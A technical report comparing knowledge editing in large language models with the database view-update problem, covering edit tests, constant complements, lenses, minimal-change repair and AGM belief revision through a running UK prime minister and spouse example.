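# Keeping a Language Model's Beliefs Coherent After Targeted Edits, Compared with the Database View-Update Problem

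## Editing one fact in a language model, and what should change with it

Knowledge editing, also called model editing, means changing a particular fact in a trained large language model without retraining it. A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues, and it learns many facts in the process. Some of what it learns was wrong in the text, and some goes out of date. Retraining is expensive, so researchers look for cheaper ways to correct one fact, or a few thousand, and leave the rest of the model as it was. Salehoof, Ramezani and colleagues (2025), in *A Dual-Axis Taxonomy of Knowledge Editing for LLMs*, date the idea to 2020.

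Editing one fact is difficult because facts depend on one another. When a country gets a new head of government, the answer to "Who is married to the head of government?" usually changes too. If a model answers one question with the new leader's name and the next with the previous leader's spouse, its beliefs are incoherent. This report uses "belief" to mean a claim that the model outputs as true and uses across questions and tasks, without assuming that the model has a mind.

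Database researchers faced a related problem decades earlier. A database stores some tables and computes others, called views, by querying the stored ones. Changing a view requires changing the stored tables, and usually several different changes would produce the requested result. The view-update problem is how to choose among them.

### Facts, edit requests and the usual tests

Most of the editing literature writes a fact as a triple (s, r, o) of subject, relation and object, for instance (United Kingdom, head of government, Boris Johnson). An edit request is an instruction to change one such fact. *MQUAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) and the survey *Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) write it as (s, r, o → o*), where o* is the new object and the subject and relation stay the same. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language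 Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) separates requests that modify a fact the model already holds from requests that inject a new one. The difference matters for relations that allow several objects. For example, a newly discovered sibling is added to the existing siblings without replacing any of them.

Researchers cannot read triples directly from a model, so they detect a fact by prompting. They insert the subject into a template for the relation to form an unfinished sentence, such as "The Prime Minister of the United Kingdom is", and compare the model's continuation with the expected object.

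A weight edit makes a small, targeted change to the model's parameters, the numbers set in training, so that the network itself produces the new answer. An external-memory edit leaves the parameters unchanged and puts the new fact in a separate store, which the system consults when it answers.

The standard tests of an edit are reliability, generality and locality. Reliability means that the model gives the new answer to the edited question. In an example from *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (2026), the updated model should answer "Who is the president of Mexico?" with "Claudia Sheinbaum". Generality means that it gives the same answer to a paraphrase, such as "Who currently leads Mexico?". Locality means that unrelated answers don't change, so an edit to the president of the United States should not affect the model's answer about the prime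 minister of the United Kingdom. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual scoring. Reliability and generality are the shares of test prompts on which the model's most probable answer is the new one. Locality is the share of unrelated prompts on which the edited model gives the same answer as the unedited model. A wrong answer that the edit leaves unchanged therefore counts as a success for locality.

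The formal definition behind these tests reveals a gap in them. Salehoof and colleagues divide all inputs into two sets. On inputs in the edit scope, which contains the original question and its paraphrases, the edited model should output the new answer. On all other inputs, its output should stay the same. After an edit that changes the British Prime Minister from Johnson to Sunak, the right answer to "Who is married to the British Prime Minister?" is "Akshata Murty". But under the definition, the model should answer "Rishi Sunak" if the question is in the scope and "Carrie Johnson" if it is not. A model that met the definition perfectly would therefore get this question wrong.

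Ren and colleagues avoid the clash by confining locality to queries unrelated to the edit and adding a fourth measure, portability, for conclusions that the edit should carry with it. They note that many studies omit portability. Cohen and colleagues address the same gap by defining the ripple effect of an edit as the set of triples that the model must add, modify or delete to match the world after the edit. The set can be small or very large. Moving Rome from Italy to France would also move the Colosseum and change the language that people speak in the city, while giving someone a new sibling has mostly local consequences. Some facts close to the edit must stay the same, such as who the mother of the person with the new sibling is.

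### The running example

The example used from here on comes from Zhong and colleagues. To collect edits that reflect real events, they compared copies of Wikidata, a public database of triples, from April 2021 and April 2023. Most of the differences were bookkeeping changes (the *Encyclopédie*, for example, was reclassified from "encyclopedia" to "written work"), so they hand-picked six relations whose changes were likely to reflect real events. One of the resulting edits is (United Kingdom, head of government, Boris Johnson → Rishi Sunak).

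Neither office-holder in the example is still in office. Andy Burnham moved into Downing Street as prime minister in July 2026 (Cleary and Sutherland, 2026, *Meet Marie-France van Heel, Wife of Britain's New Prime Minister Andy Burnham*). The example works the same way whoever holds the office, and the older names match the published experiments.

Suppose that the stored facts, before any edit, are these three:

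- Head(UK, Johnson)
- Spouse(Johnson, Carrie Johnson)
- Spouse(Sunak, Akshata Murty)

They are base facts, which the database stores directly rather than computing from other facts. The spouse of the British prime minister is a derived fact, produced by a rule: if p is the head of government of the UK and x is the spouse of p, then x is the prime minister's spouse. Applied to the three facts above, the rule gives Carrie Johnson. A question about the derived fact is a multi-hop question, because the answer requires a chain of two or more facts in which the object of one is the subject of the next.

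### Forward and backward

In the forward problem, a base fact changes and the derived facts need updating. When Head(UK, Johnson) becomes Head(UK, Sunak), the rule gives Akshata Murty as the prime minister's spouse. The edit request didn't need to include her, because her marriage to Sunak was already in the Spouse table. Johnson's marriage stays as it was. A database handles this automatically because it computes an ordinary view from the stored tables each time someone queries it.

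The backward problem starts with a change to a derived fact. Suppose someone reports that the prime minister's spouse is Akshata Murty. A derived fact has no row to overwrite, so someone must decide which base fact changed. Sunak may have taken office, or Johnson may have married Murty. Either change to the stored tables is a translation of the request, meaning a change that produces the requested view.

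| Question | Before the request | If Sunak takes office | If Johnson marries Murty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is married to the British prime minister? | Carrie Johnson | Akshata Murty | Akshata Murty |
| Who is the British prime minister? | Boris Johnson | Rishi Sunak | Boris Johnson |
| Who is married to Boris Johnson? | Carrie Johnson | Carrie Johnson | Akshata Murty |
| Who is married to Rishi Sunak? | Akshata Murty | Akshata Murty | Akshata Murty, unless a rule forbids two marriages |

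The two translations give the same answer to the question the request was about, but they differ on the surrounding facts. More elaborate translations are also possible, such as putting a third person in office and marrying that person to Murty.

Almost any reader would pick the first translation, but that preference comes from knowing about politics and marriages, and nothing in the tables expresses it. It is also not a safe general rule. Johnson divorced and remarried while in office, so a 2021 request to record Carrie Johnson as the prime minister's spouse would have had the same form as this one, but the right translation would have been to change the Spouse table and leave Head alone.

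When a user updates a view, the database must change its stored data to match, and there is usually more than one way to do so (Bancilhon and Spyratos, 1981, *Update Semantics of Relational Views*). The paper's example database has the same structure as the one above. One table assigns employees to departments, another assigns managers to departments, and a view pairs each employee with a manager. If a user of the view gives a new manager to an employee who works alone in a department, the database could record the new manager for that department, or it could move the employee to a department that the new manager already runs and close the old department. Both changes produce the same view. *Making View Update Strategies Programmable* (2018) reports that still no practical system fully supports view updating, because there are many possible strategies and often no way to rank one above another.

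Backward requests matter for language models because people correct the wrong answers they see. Salehoof and colleagues define an edit request as any input that produces a wrong output, paired with the desired output. This definition covers multi-hop questions as well as simple ones.

Even a forward-looking edit request can leave a choice of this sort open. In *EVEDIT*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2024) consider the edit "A is located near to B", where A and B are cities in different countries. The edit doesn't specify whether A has moved to B's country or B to A's. To resolve this, one needs what they call a deduction anchor, the set of existing facts that hold throughout the edit and serve as premises for working out its consequences. They prove that, for edits that contradict some of the old facts, neither an empty anchor nor one containing every fact that does not directly conflict with the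 edit gives a consistent result. When they put such edits before the question of which country A is in, models became less certain of their answers, and the drop appeared larger in models with stronger reasoning. Lower certainty is reasonable when a request is underspecified, and the result suggests that even with better models, someone will still need to specify which facts stay fixed.

### How far a model resembles a database

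Whatever a language model's weights hold corresponds to the stored tables in a database, and answers that depend on several facts correspond to views. An edit request corresponds to a table update if it names a base fact, or to a view update if it names a derived one.

"Whatever the weights hold" is deliberately vague. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) contrasts structured knowledge bases, which people can query, measure and update precisely, with language models, whose knowledge is only implicit and whose responses vary with the wording of the prompt. A database administrator can list the base tables. In a model, calling the prime minister a base fact and the prime minister's spouse a derived one describes how the facts relate in the world, but the network may not store them that way.

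In a database, a derived fact follows once both base facts are in place, but in a language model it may not. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (Karmim, Martí and colleagues, 2026) studied models that had to combine two facts in a single pass, without writing out intermediate steps. The models failed even when their accuracy on the separate facts was 97%. Extra training examples of combined facts helped with new questions about the people in those examples, but never with questions about other people.

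The other difference is that a model may have memorized the derived answer separately. Ju, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Multi-Hop Factual Shortcuts in Knowledge Editing of Large Language Models*, give the example of a model that has learned a direct link between the next Olympic Games and Asia. If the host country is edited from Japan to France, the model may still name Asia as the host continent, because it did not derive that answer from the country. To estimate how often training text could produce such links, they took 3,000 multi-hop chains and searched Wikipedia for paragraphs that name both ends of a chain. They found such paragraphs for more than two thirds of the chains. "Twitter" and "United States of America", the two ends of a question about the citizenship of Twitter's chief executive, appeared together 35,435 times.

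Co-occurrence shows only that a model could have memorized the link, but evidence from inside the networks also suggests that models use such shortcuts. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, describes work in which researchers looked for an internal representation of the middle entity (in the running example, the prime minister). They found it when a model combined the facts, but not when the question could be answered by a shortcut. Performance fell by nearly a factor of three when the shortcuts were removed.

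Databases save copies of some query results for speed. These copies, called materialized views, can also go stale when the underlying tables change. But the database keeps the query that produced each copy, so it can run the query again. A model that has memorized "Carrie Johnson" as the answer to a question about the prime minister's spouse has no record that the answer came from two other facts, and nothing marks the answer as needing an update.

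This gives the backward problem an outcome that is not in the table above. An edit aimed at the derived answer might alter only the memorized copy. The model would then name Akshata Murty as the prime minister's spouse, Boris Johnson as the prime minister and Carrie Johnson as his wife. The edit would still pass all three of the usual tests. No database translation can produce this inconsistency, since an ordinary view has no storage of its own.

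There are several ways to decide what else should change when a fact is edited. In the theory of view updates, whoever requests the change also declares which other information must stay fixed, and this determines how the request is translated into changes to the underlying database. Another approach uses integrity constraints, the rules that every permitted state of a database must satisfy, and looks for the smallest change that satisfies both the rules and the request. A system can also record a justification for each derived belief, linking it to the beliefs that support it, and withdraw the belief when it loses its last support. A probabilistic approach compares the model's credences, its degrees of belief expressed as probabilities, with those of a rational agent who has learned the new fact. In synthetic document finetuning, the model is trained on generated documents that treat the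 new claim as true, and the training determines what else changes.

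## Choosing a view-update translation by declaring what stays fixed

A database state is one complete set of contents for the stored tables. Let s be the current state and f the function that computes the view, so that f(s) is what a user of the view sees. A view update is a function u that turns the current view into the requested one. A translation is a function T on database states such that, for every permitted state s,

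f(T(s)) = u(f(s)).

In words, changing the tables and then computing the view must give the same result as changing the view directly. In the running example, f(s) is the name of the British prime minister's spouse, and u replaces whatever name is there with "Akshata Murty".

### When a translation counts as correct

This equation alone allows translations that make unrelated changes to the database. Bancilhon and Spyratos give the example of a view that lists departments and their managers. A user asks to replace a particular manager in a department that someone else runs, so the view doesn't change. Adding an employee to every department in the database would still satisfy the equation, because the view doesn't list employees. They therefore also require that T leave the database unchanged whenever u leaves the view unchanged.

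Three years earlier, Dayal and Bernstein (1978), in *On the Updatability of Relational Views*, had set a stricter standard. A correct translation had to make the requested change to the view without side effects on the rest of it, and it had to be the only database update that did so. They found that these conditions allow very few view updates, fewer than intuition would suggest. In a passage that Bancilhon and Spyratos quote, they write of the uniqueness requirement that "we do not feel comfortable with this choice" and add that they could not find a more attractive alternative.

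A request rarely fits exactly one database state, because most views leave information out and so several states fit the same request, as with the prime minister's spouse. Other requests fit no state. For example, if the database requires every head of government to be married, no valid state leaves the prime minister's spouse blank. *Incremental Relational Lenses* (2018) describes both problems.

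Franconi and Guagliardo (2012), in *The View Update Problem Revisited*, prove that when a view leaves nothing out, meaning that f never maps two states to the same view, every translatable update has exactly one translation. To find it, the database applies the update to the view and then computes the only state that produces the new view. Ordinary views don't have this property, but a view combined with a second view can.

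### Holding a complement constant

Bancilhon and Spyratos pair the view f with another view g, chosen so that the two together determine the whole database. Such a g is a complement of f. The test is that whenever two different states look the same through f, they look different through g. The pair (f(s), g(s)) then identifies the state s, and the database can translate a request by changing f(s) while keeping g(s) constant:

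T(s) = the state s′ for which f(s′) = u(f(s)) and g(s′) = g(s).

By the definition of a complement, at most one such state exists, so declaring a complement leaves each request with at most one translation. If a request has none, the database refuses it.

Most views have many complements. The whole database is a complement of every view, but a useless one, because holding it constant blocks every change. Shrinking a complement preserves every update that was already possible, along with its translation, and may allow more. Bancilhon and Spyratos prove that a view has a unique minimal complement only if it shows everything or nothing. For any other view, someone has to choose a complement, and that choice amounts to an update policy.

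They illustrate this with a table of products that records cost, sale price, profit (sale price minus cost) and profit rate (profit divided by cost). A user whose view shows only products and costs reduces every cost by 10%. For a product that cost 100 and sold for 150, three possible complements give these results:

| What stays constant | Cost | Sale price | Profit | Profit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
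| (before the request) | 100 | 150 | 50 | 50% |
| Sale price | 90 | 150 | 60 | 67% |
| Profit | 90 | 140 | 50 | 56% |
| Profit rate | 90 | 135 | 45 | 50% |

All three results satisfy the request exactly. The right one depends on how the firm sets its prices, which the view does not show.

### The prime minister's spouse under two complements

Checking a complement in the running example requires a few rules. Suppose exactly one person heads the British government, every head of government is married, and marriages are one-to-one, so no two people share a spouse. A database state then consists of an office-holder and a list of marriages.

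The Spouse table is one candidate for the complement. Suppose we know all the marriages and also know that the prime minister's spouse is x. Only one person in the table is married to x, so that person must be prime minister. The view and the Spouse table together determine the state, so the Spouse table is a complement. This depends on the one-to-one rule, because if two people could both be married to x, we couldn't tell which of them was prime minister.

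The request is to change the view from Carrie Johnson to Akshata Murty without changing the Spouse table. That table lists Murty as married to Sunak, so the office-holder must become Sunak, giving Head(UK, Sunak). No other permitted state satisfies both requirements.

Another complement consists of the Head table and the spouses of everyone who is not in office. It is a complement because, if we know that Johnson is prime minister and know every marriage except his, the view supplies the missing one. Holding this complement fixed keeps Johnson in office, so the new view requires Spouse(Johnson, Murty). It also keeps Spouse(Sunak, Murty), because Sunak is not in office. Murty would then have two husbands, which the one-to-one rule forbids, so the database must refuse the request.

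Fixing the Head table alone would not have been enough to determine a single translation. Knowing that Johnson is in office and married to Carrie Johnson doesn't reveal whom Sunak is married to, if anyone. An update that keeps the same prime minister could therefore record Johnson as married to Murty, and Sunak as either single or married to anyone new.

Each possible request can be carried out under exactly one of the two policies. If the Spouse table already lists the requested name as someone else's spouse, the database can carry out the request with marriages fixed but not with the office fixed. If the name is new to the table, the reverse holds. Carrie Johnson's name was new in the 2021 request to record her as the prime minister's spouse, so the database would have rejected the request with marriages fixed and recorded her new marriage with the office fixed. Bancilhon and Spyratos find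 the same pattern in their example of employees, departments and managers. Keeping each department's manager fixed lets a user of the view replace one employee with another but not permute the managers, while keeping each employee's department fixed allows only the permutation.

The policies can be combined. If the table lists a spouse for the requested person, the database puts that spouse in office. Otherwise, it records a new marriage for the current prime minister. Under this rule the database never has to refuse a name, and it would have handled both Johnson's remarriage and Sunak's arrival correctly. However, the result depends on earlier requests. Suppose Johnson is in office and a user asks for a newcomer, Z, as the prime minister's spouse. The database records a marriage between Johnson and Z. If the user had asked for Murty first, the database would have put Sunak in office and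 then recorded a marriage between Sunak and Z. The view shows Z in both cases, but the prime minister is different.

### Composition, undo and the main theorem

Bancilhon and Spyratos exclude this sort of dependence on order. They consider a set U of updates that users may make, and look for a translator that assigns a translation to every update in U. A translator must respect composition, meaning that two updates made in sequence must leave the database in the same state as the single update that combines them. The combined rule fails this condition because asking for Murty and then for Z has the same effect on the view as asking only for Z, but leaves the database in a different state.

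They also require U to be complete, which has two parts:

- If U contains two updates, it also contains their composition.
- After any update in U, some update in U brings the view back to what it was.

Their main theorem is that a complete set of updates has a translator exactly when all its updates are translatable under one constant complement. Any translator that handles a complete set and respects composition therefore holds a complement constant, even if its designer didn't plan it that way.

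One direction of the proof is short. If g stays constant, each update changes only f(s), so translating two updates in turn gives the same pair (f, g) as translating their composition.

The proof of the other direction starts from any translator and groups the database states, placing two states together if some translated update leads from one to the other. Completeness makes this grouping coherent, because undo guarantees that any path from s to s′ has a path back, and composition lets paths join end to end. Let g(s) be the group that contains s. Translated updates never leave a group, so they keep g constant. If two states in one group have the same view, some translated update leads from one to the other without changing the view. By the earlier condition, an unchanged view means an unchanged database, so the two states are the same and g is a complement.

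The fixed-marriages policy illustrates the theorem. Suppose the Spouse table always lists the same people, though they may change partners, and let U contain one update "make x the prime minister's spouse" for each spouse x. U is complete because two such updates in a row have the same effect as the last one alone, and a user can undo any of them by asking for the previous name. The translator puts the person married to x in office. The states this translator connects are those with the same marriages, so grouping them recovers the Spouse table as the complement.

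The supposition about the table matters because Bancilhon and Spyratos call an update translatable only if a suitable new state exists for every starting state. If Murty were missing from some permitted Spouse table, the request for her would fail their test, even though it succeeds from the current state. Cosmadakis (1983) adopts a similar condition in *Translating Updates of Relational Database Views* because users propose an update knowing only the view, so the translation has to be legal for every database consistent with that view.

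### Updates that users cannot undo

Keller (1987), in *Comment on Bancilhon and Spyratos' "Update Semantics and Relational Views"*, objects to the undo requirement, which Bancilhon and Spyratos present as something users need. Keller argues that dropping it makes other reasonable translations acceptable, and gives an example of a translator that preserves no complement.

Some everyday updates support this objection. *Properties and Update Semantics of Consistent Views* (Gottlob, Paolini and Zicari, 1985) describes a store whose database lists every piece in the warehouse by number and records whether it is broken. A vendor's view shows only how many intact pieces of each product are available. When the vendor sells one, the database must decide which piece to remove. In one version it removes the piece with the lowest number, a sensible rule because the oldest stock goes first. The sale deletes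 that piece's number, which the vendor's view never showed, so no complement can stay constant. The vendor can't undo a sale either.

The rule is orderly because anyone who knows the starting stock and the number of sales can work out which pieces remain. Gottlob and colleagues call a view consistent if the overall effect on the view determines the effect on the database, whatever sequence of operations produced it. They prove that every view with a constant complement is consistent, and that some consistent views, including the vendor's, have no constant complement.

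Their more general theory allows the complement to lose information. The designer puts the complement's possible values in a partial order, where a lower value contains no information that a higher one lacks, and an update may only lower the value or leave it unchanged. From any starting value, at most one lower or equal value may fit the new view, so the policy never leaves a choice open. For example, selling the oldest piece first and selling the newest first are policies that can use the same complement, the list of pieces, with different orders. Gottlob and colleagues prove that such policies are exactly the consistent ones.

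A translation can easily become inconsistent. Suppose the store has pieces 66 and 87 in stock and sells the newest first, and each purchase adds a piece numbered one above the current highest. Selling one piece and then buying one leaves 66 and 67, while buying first and then selling leaves 66 and 87. The view shows two pieces either way. The combined rule for the prime minister's spouse is inconsistent in the same way, so even this wider theory excludes it.

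Gottlob and colleagues point out that a constant complement doesn't require an undo operation. If a view lets its users add pieces to the warehouse but never remove them, the table of product names and prices can still stay constant. Lechtenbörger (2003), in *The Impact of the Constant Complement Approach Towards View Updating*, seems to reach the opposite conclusion for databases that use SQL, the standard query language. As Franconi and Guagliardo (2012) report the result in *On the Translatability of Views Update*, updates can be translated under a constant complement precisely when users can undo them. The two findings are compatible if "can undo" means that a reverse update is possible in principle. Reversing a change that left the complement constant also leaves it constant, so a reverse update always exists, but users who can only add pieces lack permission to make it.

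*Re-looking at the View Update Problem* (Brennan, 2022) traces Keller's dispute with Bancilhon and Spyratos to different assumptions about users, drawing on a distinction by the database theorist Stephen Hegner. Keller assumes an "open" setting, where users see both the view and the stored tables, while Bancilhon and Spyratos assume a "closed" one, where users see only the view. Being able to undo a view update with another view update matters more in the closed setting, because users have no other way to reverse a mistake. In the open setting, users can notice an unwanted side effect in the tables and repair it there.

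### Who chooses the policy

If the choice of complement depends on what the data mean, someone who knows that meaning has to choose. Keller (1986), in *Choosing a View Update Translator by Dialog at View Definition Time*, proposes asking the view's designer once, when the view is set up. For a large class of views, Keller had already listed all translations that meet five simplicity criteria, such as avoiding unnecessary changes and never changing the same row twice. Many requests still had several such translations, and views with similar structures needed different ones.

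For example, a New York manager and the manager of a baseball team might each have a view that selects some rows of a larger table. When the New York manager deletes a row from the view, the database should delete the underlying record. When the team manager does so, it should keep the record and change the entry that placed the person on the team. This difference doesn't appear in the queries that define the views. Keller's program therefore prompts the designer to specify whether users may delete rows at all, whether a deletion should remove the underlying record or alter it, and, if the latter, which column should change and to what value. Similar questions cover insertions and replacements. The system stores the resulting translator with the view, so it can translate later requests without further questions.

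The dialogue can produce policies that hold no complement constant. It also lets the designer accept side effects on a view that joins several tables, even though Dayal and Bernstein's standard forbids them. However, the designer has to foresee what kinds of requests will come. The answers would also differ between views, so Keller recommends the method for views that people define once and use many times.

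A program could instead search for a good complement itself, ideally the smallest one, since smaller complements permit more updates. Cosmadakis studied this problem for a single table whose views show some of its columns, in a thesis supervised by Christos Papadimitriou, and the two published the work jointly in 1984. Checking whether two such views are complementary takes polynomial time. So does finding a complement with no redundant columns, by starting with all the columns and removing each one that the complement can do without. But finding the complement with the fewest columns is NP-complete, which means that a fast general method for it would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems that have no known fast method.

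The proof encodes a known NP-complete problem as a table. The problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to n variables satisfies every clause in a list. The table has two columns for each variable, one for "true" and one for "false", and one column for each clause. Under the table's rules, the column for any variable setting that satisfies a clause determines that clause's column. The table also has one extra column, which is the only one the view omits. A complement must include that extra column and at least one column from each variable's pair, so a complement with only n + 1 columns assigns one truth value to each variable. Those columns determine the rest of the table exactly when the assignment satisfies every clause.

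Despite this result, the easy procedure finds a complement from which nothing can be removed. The complement it finds depends on the order in which it examines the columns, and that order has nothing to do with what the data mean. A more serious practical limit is that keeping a complement fixed can block sensible updates. In Brennan's example, an employee table uses the Social Security number as its key, and a view hides the number for privacy. Under the conditions of Cosmadakis and Papadimitriou, nobody can add a new employee through this view, because the visible columns don't determine the hidden one. Brennan would let the database add the row with the number left blank.

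### Lens laws and programmable strategies

In the 2000s, programming-language researchers took up the problem under the name of lenses. A lens is a pair of functions. The function get computes the view from the database, just as f does. The function put takes the old database state s and a desired view v and returns a new database state. Three laws describe how they should fit together:

- GetPut: put(s, get(s)) = s. If the user returns the view unchanged, the database doesn't change.
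- PutGet: get(put(s, v)) = v. After an update, the view shows exactly what the user asked for.
- PutPut: put(put(s, v), v′) = put(s, v′). A later update completely replaces the effect of an earlier one.

PutGet corresponds to the equation for a translation, and GetPut to Bancilhon and Spyratos' extra condition about unchanged views. PutPut is their composition condition, restricted to updates that set the view to a given value. Together, PutPut and GetPut guarantee that restoring the original view also restores the original source s. If a user sets the view to v and then back to get(s), the result is put(put(s, v), get(s)), which equals put(s, get(s)) by PutPut, and therefore s by GetPut.

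For the requests it accepts, the fixed-marriages policy satisfies all three laws. The combined rule satisfies GetPut and PutGet but not PutPut. For example, suppose Johnson is in office and a user requests Murty, then the newcomer Z, then Carrie Johnson again. The rule puts Sunak in office, marries him to Z, and then returns Johnson to office. The view is back where it started, but the database now records Sunak as married to Z instead of Murty.

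Many lens designers accept such behavior and require only GetPut and PutGet. This gives programmers more freedom in how they write their own strategies. *Making View Update Strategies Programmable* proposes defining a view by its update strategy instead of by a query. The programmer writes put as a set of logical rules, and the system derives get from it.

One query can have many update strategies, but a strategy that obeys GetPut and PutGet fits only one query. The view of a state s is the v for which put(s, v) = s. GetPut guarantees that such a v exists, and PutGet guarantees that it equals get(s). A programmer who writes the strategy has therefore also fixed the query. The laws don't determine which strategy is right for the data, though. "Sunak takes office" and "Johnson marries a newcomer" are both lawful ways to update the same view.

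### What an edit request to a derived fact leaves out

People who correct a language model's answers are usually in the closed setting, because they see what the model outputs but not how its weights store the facts. The standard edit request lets them specify the change they want in the view, but not a complement to hold constant.

A request to edit a derived fact is therefore incomplete. For example, the request (United Kingdom, spouse of the head of government, Carrie Johnson → Akshata Murty) doesn't determine whether the edited model should name Sunak or Johnson as prime minister. Adding "with all marriages unchanged" gives each surrounding question one right answer, provided the rules about office and marriage are in place. If neither this nor another declaration settles the matter, the editor needs some other way to choose, such as preferring the translation that changes least.

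The usual locality test can't supply the missing declaration because it checks unrelated facts, and the two translations differ only on related ones. The capital of France, for example, is the same whether Sunak takes office or Johnson marries Murty.

The closest counterpart in the editing literature is the deduction anchor of Liu and colleagues. They found that neither an empty anchor nor a maximal one works. View updates are roughly similar, since holding nothing constant leaves the choice of translation open and holding the whole database constant blocks every change. A complement adds a precise test of whether enough has been declared, because the complement and the view together must determine everything else in the database. An anchor is a list of facts for one edit, while a complement is a policy that someone chooses before any request arrives. For a model with many thousands of editable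 facts, a policy for each relation is more practical. An editor could decide once, as in Keller's dialogue, whether a new name for a leader's spouse should normally mean a new leader or a new marriage.

Whether such a policy should satisfy PutPut depends on what the request is for. If the request reports a change in the world, the result can rightly depend on the order of edits, because a newcomer who marries the prime minister marries whoever is in office at the time. If the request corrects a mistake, the result shouldn't depend on the order, because someone who enters a wrong correction and then withdraws it would expect the model to return to its earlier beliefs, including those about other people's marriages. The form of the edit request doesn't distinguish these cases either.

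The usual tests of editing also give no credit for refusing a request. Under a constant complement, some requests have no acceptable translation, and the system should leave the database unchanged and tell the user why. Suppose an edit request names Johnson as Murty's husband while Sunak is still recorded as married to her. An editing method that refused the request would score zero for reliability on it, while one that overwrote the answer would get full marks.

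## Keeping integrity constraints with the least change

An editor without a declared complement can still choose among the possible results of a request by preferring the one that changes the least. On this view, an edit is coherent when the new fact and every integrity constraint hold, and as little else as possible has changed. Wijsen (2005), in *Database Repairing Using Updates*, defines a database repair in nearly the same way, as a minimal change that makes the data satisfy the constraints.

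### A marriage that ends two others

The running example keeps two of its earlier rules, that each country has exactly one head of government and that marriage is one-to-one. A new rule makes marriage symmetric: if x is married to y, then y is married to x. The Spouse table therefore lists each marriage twice, once under each spouse's name. Suppose that Johnson is prime minister and a user asks the database to record that he is married to Akshata Murty. Symmetry requires a second row that lists Murty as married to Johnson. Neither may have another spouse, so the database must also remove both rows for Johnson's marriage to Carrie Johnson and both rows for Murty's marriage to Sunak. Adding two rows and removing four is the smallest change that records the new marriage and satisfies the constraints. Johnson stays in office, so Murty becomes the prime minister's spouse.

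After the edit, Carrie Johnson and Rishi Sunak could be single, married to other people, or married to each other. A minimal change adds no new marriage for either of them, because no constraint requires one. *Dynamic Aspects*, a chapter of the textbook *Foundations of Databases*, explains two conventions for interpreting the missing rows. Under the closed-world assumption, a fact that doesn't follow from the stored ones counts as false, so both people are single. Under the open-world assumption, such a fact may be true or false, so their marital status is unknown.

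The open-world reading suits a language model better. After this edit, the model should stop naming Murty as Sunak's wife, but it has no other name to give. The correct answer is "I don't know", which would be marked wrong by a test that requires a new name for every changed fact.

Adding constraints can remove this uncertainty, but the result is not always sensible. If the Spouse table had to keep listing the same people, as in an example from the previous section, it would have to record Carrie Johnson and Sunak as married to each other.

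### When several smallest changes exist

*On the Semantics of Updates in Databases* (Fagin, Ullman and Vardi, 1983) treats a database as a theory, meaning a set of sentences. An update replaces that theory with one that differs from it as little as possible. If several new theories tie for the smallest change, the update keeps them all.

*Dynamic Aspects* gives a formal version of this approach. Inserting a sentence into a theory T means finding a new theory that contains it. One candidate is better than another if the sentences it removes from T are a proper subset of those the other removes. If both remove the same sentences, the one that adds less is better. The best results therefore come from keeping as much of T as is consistent with the new sentence, so that restoring any removed sentence would produce a contradiction.

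Suppose that T contains p, q and the rule "p and q imply r", and someone discovers that r is false. All three sentences can't stay, but any two of them can:

- If p and q stay, the rule goes.
- If p and the rule stay, q is false.
- If q and the rule stay, p is false.

Each option removes a different sentence, so none is better than the others. The database can join the three resulting theories with "or", giving a theory that is true whenever at least one of them is. Here the combined theory is that r is false and at least one of p and q is true.

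In the running example, let p be "Johnson is prime minister", q "Johnson is married to Carrie Johnson" and r "Carrie Johnson is the prime minister's spouse". Someone who learns only that r is false can't tell whether Johnson has left office or the marriage has ended. It makes little sense to give up the rule that p and q together imply r, since the rule only defines "the prime minister's spouse", but the comparison by subsets treats it like any other sentence.

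Giving each sentence a priority level addresses this. The database compares removals at the highest level before comparing them at lower ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) credits Fagin, Ullman and Vardi with introducing these priorities. If the rule has the highest priority, exactly one of p and q is true. If facts about marriages also rank above facts about offices, q stays and Johnson is out of office.

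This ranking gives the same result as holding the marriages constant. *Dynamic Aspects* notes that the method can handle view updates in general by giving the complement the highest priority. Unlike the constant-complement approach, the method never rejects a request. It removes even the highest-ranked sentences if the request requires it, so a rule that must always hold needs separate protection.

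In *Notes on "On the semantics of updates in databases"* (1983), John McCarthy commented on a preliminary version of that paper. He suspected that a database needs still more structure than priorities, and noted that the paper didn't discuss the consequences of a view having many complements. He also recalled that Thomas Jefferson supposedly found it easier to believe that two scientists would lie than that stones would fall from the sky. Jefferson ranked a general rule above a report, as most ranking schemes would, and so kept a false belief, since meteorites exist.

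Keeping every minimal result also takes a lot of computation. Thirty unrelated requests with two results each would leave more than a billion combinations, and *Dynamic Aspects* reports that insertion under this scheme is NP-hard. A user could still get consistent answers from such a database, which Wijsen defines as the answers that every repaired version gives. In the example, the database could report that Carrie Johnson is not the prime minister's spouse, but it could not name the prime minister.

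### The AGM postulates and the Levi identity

Philosophers and logicians studied the same problem as belief revision. Their standard model, called AGM after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, dates from 1985. It represents beliefs by a set K that already contains everything that follows from it. Revising K by a new belief p produces a set written K * p. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents them, the basic postulates for revision require the following:

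- K * p contains everything that follows from it.
- It contains p.
- It contains nothing beyond what follows from K and p together.
- If p doesn't contradict K, no old belief is lost.
- K * p is consistent unless p contradicts itself.
- Logically equivalent new beliefs lead to the same result.

Two supplementary postulates cover requests that combine two claims. Together, they require that if q is compatible with K * p, revising by "p and q" gives the same result as revising by p and then adding q without removing anything.

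The Levi identity, named after the philosopher Isaac Levi, breaks revision into two steps:

K * p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p.

Here ¬p means "not p". Contraction (÷) gives up a belief along with as few others as possible. Expansion (+) adds a belief and everything that then follows. So to accept p, one first stops believing ¬p and then adds p.

Suppose an editor wants a model to believe that Boris Johnson is married to Akshata Murty. The model already believes that Johnson is married to Carrie Johnson and that Murty is married to Rishi Sunak. Because marriage is one-to-one, either belief rules out the new one. The usual form of the edit request, (Boris Johnson, spouse, Carrie Johnson → Akshata Murty), includes only Johnson's existing marriage, so a method that changes only what the request covers leaves the belief that Murty is married to Sunak, which contradicts the edit.

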